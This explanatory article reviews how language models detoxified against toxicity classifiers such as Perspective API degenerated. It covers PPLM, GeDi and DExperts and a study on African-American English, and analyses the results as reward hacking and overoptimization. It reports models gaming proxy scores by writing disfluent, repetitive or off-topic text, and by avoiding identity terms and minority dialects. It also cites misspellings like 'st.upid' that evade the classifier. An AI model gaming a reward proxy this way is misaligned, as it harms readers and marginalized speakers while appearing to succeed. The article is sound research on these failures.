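# How language models optimized against toxicity classifiers degenerated

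## Toxicity classifiers, and what it means to optimize against one

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the web, so it learns to produce insults, slurs and threats along with recipes and news. Methods meant to make it produce less abuse are called detoxification. From 2019 on, many of them relied on a toxicity classifier, a second program that scores how likely people are to find a text rude, disrespectful or hateful. A classifier can score millions of texts for almost nothing, whereas human judges are slow and expensive, and reading abuse all day harms them. Researchers therefore used the classifier's score to choose what a language model learned from, to pick among its outputs, and eventually to train the model directly for better scores.

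The models' toxicity scores fell, but some models became repetitive or disfluent, some wrote almost nothing, and some lost the ability to write about minority groups or in their dialects. Human judges also saw less improvement than the scores suggested. AI safety researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains reward in a way that does not serve, or that harms, the goal the reward stands for. How well that description fits the detoxified models depends on what the classifiers measured and how strongly the researchers optimized against them.

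### From rated comments to a score

Most of this research uses Perspective API, a free online toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it and describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until December 31, 2026.

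To build the Perspective API, Google and Jigsaw took millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy" (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The instructions to raters were looser. Hartmann and colleagues point out that raters could label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. A neural network then learns to predict the ratings from the text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before.

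*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind study, describes one way to train a toxicity classifier. The researchers used Perspective and also trained a small classifier of their own, whose target for each comment was the fraction of raters who called it toxic. If seven in ten raters did, the target y is 0.7, and training adjusts the network's output p to reduce the cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals 0.7.

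So the score estimates how likely a reader is to object to a text, regardless of severity. Welbl and colleagues stress that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is more toxic. A plain "you're an idiot", which nearly every rater flags, can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss, even though the threat is worse.

A Perspective score can overstate the probability that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates the score on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, and no real comment section looks like that. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) relied on this calibration to treat the score as a probability. On a half-toxic dataset, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. If only one comment in ten is toxic, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 27 for the same evidence, or a probability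 of about 0.21. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) found a gap of roughly this size. Five trained annotators judged 1,000 tweets aimed at British parliamentary candidates, and a Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that they would call the tweet toxic.

Lowering a text's toxicity score from 0.9 to 0.3 probably spares some readers an insult. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.02 mostly increases the classifier's confidence about a text that few people would have minded. But optimizing for a lower score rewards a given reduction equally in either range.

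The score also matches human judgment less closely on machine-written text than on human writing. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgments on 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The correlation was 0.83 for the documents and 0.65 for GPT-2's texts. Both samples are small, but the gap is plausible because Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote in discussions.

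### Faults that researchers had already found

The best-known fault, described by Jigsaw's own staff, is that a classifier can give a harmless sentence a high toxicity score because it contains a word like "gay". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and reports that early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so the network learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. Another naively trained model, which Jigsaw used as an example in a talk, gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." a score of 0.82.

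Dixon and colleagues tried to repair this by adding 4,620 harmless passages that contained the affected identity terms (words that name a social group). This reduced the unevenness of false alarms across terms by a little under 30%, with almost no loss of accuracy. AlgorithmWatch found in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* that the public Perspective service gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a toxicity score of 32%, but only 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman".

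Dialect causes similar trouble, even when a text names no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, though in African-American English it is an ordinary way to say "I saw him yesterday", which scored 6%. They also trained a classifier on a widely used collection of rated tweets. Among tweets that raters had not found offensive, it labelled 46.3% of those in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

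Part of that fault comes from the ratings, not the network. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to say it could offend someone. Their average answer fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). A better network trained on the original ratings would reproduce the raters' mistake more accurately.

The opposite error, a low score for abusive text, was easy to provoke. Hosseini and colleagues took example sentences from Perspective's demonstration page and altered the insulting words by a letter or a dot, leaving them readable. Changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered one sentence's score from 86% to 2%, and changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered another's from 84% to 20%. Changing the first sentence to say "They're not stupid" removed the insult but only lowered the score to 74%. Nine years later, *Not-in-Perspective*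 (2026) reported no significant improvement since that work.

Both errors matter more once a language model learns from the score. A false alarm in content moderation gets somebody's comment removed, but in detoxification it penalizes the model for using a harmless subject or dialect, and the easy way to a lower score is to avoid it. If the classifier misses misspelled insults, a model could in principle lower its score by keeping the abuse and changing the spelling. Researchers had published evidence of both kinds of error by 2019.

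### How researchers measure a language model's toxicity

Most of the later studies report results on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They drew 100,000 sentences from an open replica of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale because toxic sentences are rare in ordinary text. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, meaning they score at least 0.5.

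The model under test then writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective scores every continuation without the prompt. Two numbers summarize the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

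An invented example with three prompts, and four continuations each instead of 25, shows the arithmetic:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.45 | 0.45 | no |
| C | 0.30, 0.91, 0.20, 0.75 | 0.91 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.45 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.66, and toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. The average continuation scores only 0.30, and three of the twelve exceed 0.5. Both metrics measure a model's worst behaviour, so they are much higher than a typical output would suggest. GPT-2, given non-toxic prompts, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. If each of the 25 continuations had the same independent probability p of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.48, which makes p about 2.6%. With toxic prompts, the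 two metrics rose to 0.75 and 0.88.

The protocol has several limitations. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge toxicity, and that cutting the text off there can leave a fragment such as "ass" at the end, which triggers the classifier. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed that Jigsaw's updates to Perspective also change the scores over time. A more basic limitation is that neither metric measures quality. A model that answered all 100,000 prompts with the same polite sentence would score almost perfectly on both. Researchers must measure quality separately, for instance with perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text, where a high value suggests disfluent writing) or by asking people.

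### Four ways of applying pressure

Detoxification methods use the classifier's score at different points, which affects how much the score can change the model. They range roughly from filtering the training data, which allows the least change, to reinforcement learning, which allows the most.

In filtering, researchers score the training documents once, before training the language model, and drop those above a threshold. When Welbl and colleagues filtered a large web corpus, a threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. The model never receives a score for anything it writes, so it cannot adapt to the classifier's quirks, but its training data lacks any documents the classifier wrongly flagged.

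Selection works on finished outputs. In the same study, the model wrote up to four continuations, stopping as soon as one scored below 0.01 on the researchers' own classifier. If none did, the program returned the lowest-scoring of the four. Choosing among four draws can make a text at most four times as likely as before, and it can't produce a text that the original model would never write.

Steering changes the model's output during generation. In Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), an early steering method, a small classifier takes the model's internal state as input, and at every step the program adjusts that state to lower the predicted toxicity. The adjustment also includes a term that pulls the model's predictions back towards those of the original model. The adjustments accumulate from word to word, so steering can produce text that selection among a few samples would not.

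Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Here researchers regard the language model as a policy, something that chooses text and can learn to choose differently. The policy writes many continuations, each earns a reward (usually one minus its toxicity score), and training raises the probability of whatever earned more. Over thousands of rounds even a small, consistent advantage in the score can reshape how the model writes. To limit this, researchers commonly train for the reward minus a penalty:

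average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the classifier's score, averaged over texts that the trained policy π writes. In the second, π₀ is the original model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the trained policy has moved away from it. KL is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over texts that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the original model to increase its reward.

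The objective is highest when the policy gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(text) × exp(reward / β). AlgorithmWatch's two sentences had toxicity scores of 0.32 and 0.03, so their rewards are 0.68 and 0.97. With β = 1, the probability of the sentence about the Black woman falls relative to the other by a factor of exp(0.29), or about 1.3. With β = 0.1 the factor is exp(2.9), about 18, and with β = 0.05 it is about 330. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but the example shows how a modest bias in a classifier can make a model almost stop writing about a subject when β is small.

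The KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, whether good or bad. It protects fluency only indirectly, because the original model was fluent, and it has no separate protection for dialects or subjects that the classifier scores as more toxic.

### Reward hacking, and what to ask of each case

The standard early account of reward hacking is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They describe it as a case where the designer's objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes closes its eyes. One cause they list is Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks the goal under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it under strong optimization. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down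 the drain. They also warn that a learned reward, such as a toxicity classifier used to train a model, may give wildly wrong values for unusual inputs.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from "negative side effects." A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way because its designers left vases out of the objective, not because it gamed the reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is broader. It distinguishes the true reward, which covers everything the designers want, from a proxy, the measurable stand-in that the system optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor results by the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any proxy meets this condition. If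 every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant. It therefore matters less whether a toxicity score is hackable in principle than whether a given training run optimized it far enough for the score and the true reward to diverge.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition of reward hacking must set a threshold for "poor results" and require the proxy to be sensible to begin with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition: the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking means doing worse than that policy on the true reward. For detoxification, the natural reference is the original, untreated model. This is a demanding standard for calling something hacking,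 since a model that has become much less toxic and slightly duller may well be better on balance.

These definitions suggest four questions for each case.

1. Did the score improve? Without that there was no successful optimization, and a bad model is just a bad model. Since a method can exploit the particular errors of the classifier it works against, it helps to have a held-out classifier as well, one that had no part in producing the outputs.

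2. Did something that people wanted get worse? Fluency, variety, relevance to the prompt and the ability to write about and for everyone are all candidates. Human ratings are the most direct evidence, provided that the raters answered questions about the thing that went wrong.

3. Did the damage grow with the optimization pressure? If stricter filters, stronger steering, longer training or a smaller β bring lower scores and worse text together, the proxy and the goal are coming apart as Goodhart's law predicts, a pattern known as overoptimization. One bad model at a single setting could equally be the result of a bug or a poor choice of learning rate.

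4. Was the classifier wrong about toxicity, or did it simply not measure the thing that got worse? When a model stops using the word "gay" because harmless sentences containing it score high, the classifier has made an error and the model has profited from it, which is close to the robot with its eyes shut. When a model repeats a bland phrase forever, the low score is correct, because the phrase is not toxic. By Skalse and colleagues' definition that can still be reward hacking, as long as the true reward includes readable text. For Amodei and colleagues it looks more like the broken vase.

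## Steering generation with a classifier: low toxicity scores, less fluent text (2019–2021)

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, published between late 2019 and 2021, steer a language model without changing its weights. Later papers on detoxification routinely use them as baselines. In the most widely copied comparison, GeDi and DExperts cut toxicity scores sharply, while PPLM barely changed them. All three produced text with higher perplexity than unsteered GPT-2. Human ratings indicate that steering made the writing worse for only some of the methods and settings, though many readers take the higher perplexity as proof of damage.

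### How PPLM follows a classifier's gradient

When GPT-2 adds a word, it does not reprocess the whole text. It keeps a cache of internal numbers for every word so far and computes the next word's probabilities from the cache. PPLM works by altering this cache. For each new word, as Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, describe it, the program goes through four steps:

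1. It runs the language model and passes the model's internal state, averaged over the text, to a small classifier, which returns a probability that the text is toxic.
2. It computes the gradient, meaning how much a small change to each number in the cache would lower that probability.
3. It shifts the cache a short distance in the direction that lowers the probability fastest. It repeats the first three steps up to ten times.
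4. It runs the language model from the altered cache and draws the next word from the new probabilities.

Each shift adds α · g / ‖g‖^γ to the cache, where g is the gradient and α is the step size. The detoxification experiments used γ = 1, which divides the gradient by its own length. Every step is therefore the same length, however small the gradient, so the steering does not weaken once the text is harmless.

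Four volunteers labelled the generated texts. On trigger strings designed to provoke racist output, PPLM reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

### Why the gradient can lead away from real text

PPLM's toxicity classifier is a single linear layer, trained on rated comments from a public Jigsaw competition. As an invented example, suppose it uses two features, with log-odds of toxicity equal to 2a + b. Feature a tracks insults, and feature b tracks sloppy spelling because rude commenters in the training data often typed carelessly. Following the gradient to reduce toxicity lowers both features. Lowering a still improves the score after the insults are gone, and the log-odds have no lower limit. At a = −4 and b = −2 they are −10, a toxicity probability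 of about 0.00005. If no training comment came near those values, the training data provide no evidence about such states. Text generated from them may be stilted or meaningless, and the score will not reflect it.

Dathathri and colleagues knew of this danger from work on image classifiers and warned that unchecked steering soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", inputs that get a confident but wrong score. They added two safeguards to keep PPLM close to the original model. One is a KL term in the gradient, with a weight of 0.01. The other mixes the altered probabilities p̃ with the original probabilities p, in proportion to p̃^0.9 × p^0.1 in the detoxification experiments. This mixing is only a weak constraint. If the altered model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the original gave it 1 in 10,000, the mixture still gives it 0.21 before rescaling.

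In other experiments, they also generated ten texts at a time, discarded repetitive ones, and kept those with the best classifier scores. For detoxification, they generated only one text and set the repetition threshold to zero, which disabled this third safeguard.

Dathathri and colleagues' ablation study compares versions of their method with and without the gradient step, and with and without the selection among samples. Every version keeps the KL term and the mixing, so the study can't show how much either helps, but it does show that they are not enough to keep the text fluent. When GPT-2 was steered towards positive or negative sentiment, the gradient step alone raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but human fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Adding the selection step brought fluency back up to 3.29. Steering towards a topic lowered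 fluency less, from 3.60 to 3.39.

Their clearest example of overoptimization comes from steering text towards a topic, not away from toxicity. They steered GPT-2's continuations of "The potato" towards science by rewarding a high total probability for the words on a science list. At the usual step size of 0.01, GPT-2 wrote a readable paragraph about potatoes and health. At 0.05 it began repeating "experiment" after one sentence, and at 0.1 it wrote almost nothing else. Repeating a listed word raises the reward. Using a smaller step or stopping the steering after the first 20 words reduced the problem.

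### Reweighting the next word: GeDi and DExperts

GeDi, from Salesforce, avoids gradients during generation. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a smaller language model on comments that each began with a label, toxic or non-toxic. This guide model can give any text two probabilities, one under each label. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns them into a classification:

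P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

(The program also adjusts for the text's length.) GeDi computes this for the text so far plus each possible next word, and then sets

new probability ∝ P(word under GPT-2) × P(non-toxic | text and word)^ω

GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with two runs of the guide, which makes it more than 30 times faster than PPLM. The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. If GPT-2 assigns two words equal probability, and their non-toxic probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, then at ω = 1 the first word becomes 1.125 times as likely as the second. At ω = 30, the setting in the comparison below, it becomes 34 times as likely, although both words are probably harmless.

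DExperts has no separate classifier at all. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one copy of GPT-2, the "expert", on 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic, and another, the "anti-expert", on 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had. They combined the models as follows:

new probability ∝ P(word under GPT-2) × [P(word under expert) / P(word under anti-expert)]^α

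With the paper's setting of α = 2, if a word is four times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, its probability relative to a neutral word falls by a factor of 16.

DExperts and GeDi both steer using the ratio of a text's probabilities under a non-toxic and a toxic model, which GeDi applies through Bayes' rule. They differ more in how they handle improbable words. DExperts first discards every word outside the most probable 90% of GPT-2's distribution, so steering can't introduce a word that GPT-2 would almost never use there. GeDi filters words by the guide model's toxicity estimate instead of GPT-2's probability, so it can keep a strange word that scores as very safe.

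The expert also helps keep the text fluent. Both extra models learned from online comments, so features common to comments in general largely cancel out of the ratio. When Liu and colleagues used plain GPT-2 in place of the expert, steering also pushed the text away from harmless features of comments. Perplexity rose from 32 to 52, and variety in three-word sequences fell.

### The common comparison

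Liu and colleagues ran all three methods on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it is slow). They scored toxicity with Perspective and measured perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a reinforcement learning method, reprinted these results and added a test on prompts for short stories.

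| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25.5 or 11.3 | 0.610 | 13.0 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.590 | 36.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.050 | 91.2 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.156 | 42.5 |

Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 25.45 for GPT-2, but Lu and colleagues, who cite them as the source, print 11.31 without explanation. In Lu and colleagues' table for sentiment steering, GPT-2's perplexity also changes from 29.28 to 11.42, and one of the DExperts figures changes from 45.83 to 25.83. The value of 25.45 is the safer baseline because it comes from the same experiment as the figures for the steered models. DExperts raises perplexity by 27% relative to 25.45, but almost triples it relative to 11.31. GPT-2's 13.0 on story prompts may have the same problem.

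### What else raises perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log P(word | preceding words) over a text. A value of 25 means that the words were, on a geometric average, as hard to predict as a draw from 25 equally likely options. In a 20-word text, replacing two words with ones that are each ten times less probable raises perplexity from 25.5 to about 32.4. GeDi's 60.0 corresponds to replacing seven or eight words this way. Some increase is a natural result of detoxification, because if the likeliest continuation of a prompt is an insult, even a good polite alternative raises perplexity.

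A change of genre also raises perplexity. Liu and colleagues generated text from their non-toxic expert without steering and got a perplexity of 40.6, higher than for DExperts or PPLM. The expert had learned to write like online commenters, and GPT-2 XL predicts that kind of writing less well than general web text.

The way a program picks words from the probabilities can matter more than the steering method. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) ran GeDi and DExperts at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the program choose the most probable word almost every time. On 1,199 especially difficult prompts, GeDi had a perplexity of 7.5 and DExperts 4.2. GeDi's perplexity was 60.0 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, where it was the only method run with a repetition penalty. This penalty makes words that have already appeared less likely, and it probably accounts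 for some of the 60.0.

Mean perplexity can also mislead. In the sentiment experiments, PPLM's mean was 142 for positive steering and 182 for negative, which Liu and colleagues attribute to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. If 24 continuations have a perplexity of 25 and one has 3,000, the mean is 144, so a high mean can reflect occasional complete failures rather than consistently bad writing.

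### What human readers noticed

For DExperts, the higher perplexity had little visible effect. Liu and colleagues had three raters judge each of 960 pairs of continuations, a quarter of which compared DExperts with GPT-2. The raters found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2 and picked it as the less toxic one 10% more often than the reverse. A small margin is expected, because only about 3% of GPT-2's individual continuations of these prompts are toxic. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) reports a slight loss of fluency, with ratings of 3.86 out of 5 for GPT-2 and 3.71 for DExperts.

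The evidence on GeDi's fluency is mixed. In the test by Krause and colleagues, GeDi reduced toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale, and linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. But they always chose the most probable word and applied a repetition penalty to every model, which gives tidier text than the random sampling Liu and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues asked raters to compare each older method with their own, so the older methods can be judged against the same baseline. On story prompts, raters found Lu and colleagues' method more fluent than GeDi in 41% of comparisons and less fluent in 14%. Against unsteered GPT-2, the figures were 26% and 21%. GeDi's perplexity of 91.2 on stories therefore probably reflects worse writing.

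Perplexity also doesn't always match human judgments of fluency. In the sentiment experiment, PPLM's gradient step reduced fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, but perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8. In the same study, a version of GPT-2 trained on human preferences for positive text had a perplexity of 217, yet raters found its text more fluent than text produced with PPLM's gradient step alone.

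The best-understood flaw of perplexity as a measure of fluency is that repetition lowers it. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model predicts it again with high confidence. If ten words have a probability of 0.04 each and ten repeated words follow at 0.9 each, the perplexity of all twenty is about 5, compared with 25 for the first ten. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) confirmed that adding meaningless repetition to sentences lowers their perplexity, and *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) dismissed its own perplexity results for steered models for this reason. The potato text that ends up repeating "experiment" might therefore get a better perplexity than a good paragraph. Repetition probably did not distort the comparison of the three detoxification methods much, since their outputs had almost the same variety of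 two-word sequences as GPT-2's.

### Exploited classifier or collateral damage

Perspective's scores help separate these explanations, because none of the three methods used them during generation. If a method only exploited quirks of its own classifier, its Perspective scores should have improved little. For GeDi and DExperts they improved greatly, and human raters also found less toxicity. Most of the lost fluency here therefore looks like collateral damage, because the steering signal left out readability, as the box-moving robot's objective left out the vase. The damage grew with steering strength. As Liu and colleagues raised α from 1.0 to 2.2, toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly. At their chosen setting, though, readers got less toxic text with little or no loss of fluency, which is hard to call reward hacking under any of the definitions.

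PPLM is the most likely case of a fooled classifier, because its perplexity rose while its toxicity scores from Perspective hardly changed. Liu and colleagues used a step size of 0.20, ten times the one in the original detoxification experiments, which would make fooling more likely. A poorly tuned or badly retrained classifier could produce the same result. Distinguishing these explanations would require the steering classifier's own scores for the finished texts, which the comparison does not include.

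PPLM had done better in an earlier test. Gehman and colleagues found that it lowered the toxicity probability of a smaller GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.17, but they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, compared with 25 for GPT-2. With 10 continuations, unsteered GPT-2 would have scored between 0.23 and 0.48, so the smaller sample explains part of the improvement, but not all of it.

Perspective is not a fully independent measure of the three methods. They were trained on comments from Jigsaw's competitions, and Jigsaw also built Perspective, so the steering models and Perspective may make the same errors about harmless dialects and identity terms. If so, a method that avoided such language would appear less toxic to both. In 2021 researchers at Berkeley and the University of Washington tested GeDi and other detoxification methods on text in African-American English.

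## Avoiding minority dialects and identity terms: the Berkeley and Washington study (2021)

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that several detoxification methods made GPT-2 much worse at predicting harmless tweets in African-American English or about minority groups. The loss was smaller for harmless tweets in white-aligned English. They blamed biased labels in the toxicity training data. If they are right, part of the improvement in toxicity scores came from the classifiers' mistakes about harmless language, whereas the lost fluency in the earlier comparison looked more like a side effect. None of the methods used reinforcement learning.

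### Four methods and three sets of tweets

Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, using Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset as training data. Two were PPLM and GeDi. The third, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains GPT-2 further on nontoxic comments with the aim of making abusive language less likely. The fourth, output filtering, generates ten continuations and returns the one that PPLM's classifier scores as least toxic.

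The researchers dropped every comment that 10% to 50% of raters had called toxic, because the raters disagreed. This rule removes a harmless comment if one rater in five misread it as toxic, so harmless comments in minority dialects may be even scarcer in the nontoxic training text than in the original dataset.

The dialect tweets come from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 2,019 tweets that a statistical model had classified as African-American English with at least 99.9% confidence, and paid crowdworkers to translate them into standard English. The "white-aligned" tweets are these translations, not tweets that anyone posted. Native speakers of the dialect checked 156 pairs and found that the two versions had the same meaning in 90% of them.

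The pairs differ in more than grammar, though, because Groenwold and colleagues told the translators to replace the n-word but keep swear words that are not specific to the dialect. This matters less for the tests on nontoxic tweets, because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to select those, and it probably flagged many tweets containing the n-word as toxic.

The third set contains 1,000 tweets with at least one of 26 identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Mexican" or "Muslim". Xu and colleagues again kept only tweets that Perspective rated nontoxic. Perspective sometimes flags harmless sentences because they contain identity terms, so the filter probably removed some of the tweets that detoxified models handle worst. The results may therefore understate the damage.

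### How much worse the predictions became

Xu and colleagues measured how well each detoxified model predicted the tweets, whereas the comparison of steering methods used a separate model to measure the perplexity of text that the steered models had written. In their test, a high perplexity means that the detoxified model would be very unlikely to write such a tweet itself. Repetitive output can't distort this result, because the detoxified model doesn't generate anything.

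The test excluded filtering because it only chooses among finished texts and leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged. All the methods tested raised perplexity sharply on toxic tweets, as intended, but they also raised it unevenly on nontoxic tweets. Under PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. These factors apply per token, so a 20-token tweet becomes about 3 million times less probable at 2.1 and about 5 trillion times less probable at 4.3.

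Xu and colleagues set GeDi's ω to 0.3 for this test because its usual strength, ω = 30, gave nearly infinite perplexities. To see how much the setting matters, suppose a word is six times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, roughly the imbalance that Jigsaw's researchers found for "gay" in Wikipedia comments. Bayes' rule then gives the word a non-toxic probability of 1/7, compared with 1/2 for a neutral word. At ω = 0.3, GeDi multiplies the word's probability relative to the neutral word by (2/7)^0.3, or 0.69. At ω = 30, the factor is (2/7)^30, about 5 in 100 quadrillion, so the model would practically never use the word.

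Xu and colleagues then tested how the damage depends on ω. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on their translations. With strong steering, it was almost 400 times as high. Steering had thus made the average token in the original tweets about 130 times less probable relative to the translations. This average is geometric, so a few words with extremely low probabilities could account for much of the drop. We therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether GeDi penalized the dialect's grammar or mainly some of its vocabulary.

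Xu and colleagues conclude that detoxified models have trouble both understanding and writing the dialect. For GeDi, the evidence supports only the claim about writing. GeDi only reweights GPT-2's next-word probabilities, so it leaves GPT-2's ability to understand the dialect intact. DAPT changes the model's weights, so it may impair that ability too.

### What crowdworkers saw

For the human test, Xu and colleagues took 50 tweets in each dialect, gave the models the first half of each, and had them write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers judged each example. They compared a continuation from plain GPT-2 with one from a randomly chosen detoxification method and answered four questions:

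- Which is less toxic, by Jigsaw's definition?
- Which is more fluent, meaning more coherent?
- Which is more topical, meaning that it follows logically from the prompt?
- Which is closer in style, so that a casual prompt gets a casual continuation?

Every method produced less toxic text than GPT-2, but filtering helped little because GPT-2 rarely wrote a nontoxic continuation of a toxic prompt, even in ten attempts. Crowdworkers found every method except DAPT less fluent than GPT-2, and more than 80% found GeDi less topical.

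On prompts in African-American English, the detoxified models did worse on all the quality measures, and worst on topicality. All the models tended to change the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality half as often as they did on white-aligned prompts. In one published example, a man tells someone that he may be a virgin. GeDi continued the standard English version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the original African-American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

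GPT-2 was already worse at continuing dialect prompts than standard English ones. In a test by Groenwold and colleagues, raters preferred its continuation of the standard English prompt in 54.5% of pairs and its continuation of the dialect prompt in 32.8%. The detoxified models did even worse than GPT-2 on the dialect prompts.

The test is small, however. If each prompt appeared with only one method, each combination of method and dialect had about a dozen prompts. Some of the dialect prompts, including the one about the virgin, contain the n-word, while their translations do not. Plain GPT-2 repeated the slur in its continuation. Staying in the style of such a prompt can itself produce a high toxicity score, which further pushes a detoxified model to change the subject.

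### Do biased labels explain the damage?

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data that does not reflect what the label is meant to measure. Because raters misread African-American English and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, both the dialect and identity terms are overrepresented in comments labelled toxic. PPLM and GeDi then steer text away from both, and filtering selects against them. DAPT can produce the same effect without a classifier. If the nontoxic comments contain little of the dialect, further training on them makes GPT-2 worse at modelling it.

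The effect of steering strength supports part of this argument. Raising ω only increases the weight given to the guide model's toxicity estimate, so the growing gap between the dialects must come from that estimate. Xu and colleagues report that the gap grew with stronger detoxification for all the techniques, as would be expected from overoptimizing a faulty proxy.

Bad estimates could also come from a change of domain, since the methods learned from online comments but were tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this change probably caused part of the increase in perplexity on white-aligned tweets. It could also widen the gap between dialects if the comments were mostly in standard English, because the crowdworkers' translations would resemble them more than the original tweets do. A guide model trained on few examples of the dialect could give bad estimates for it even if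 the labels were perfect, and a larger ω would amplify those errors too.

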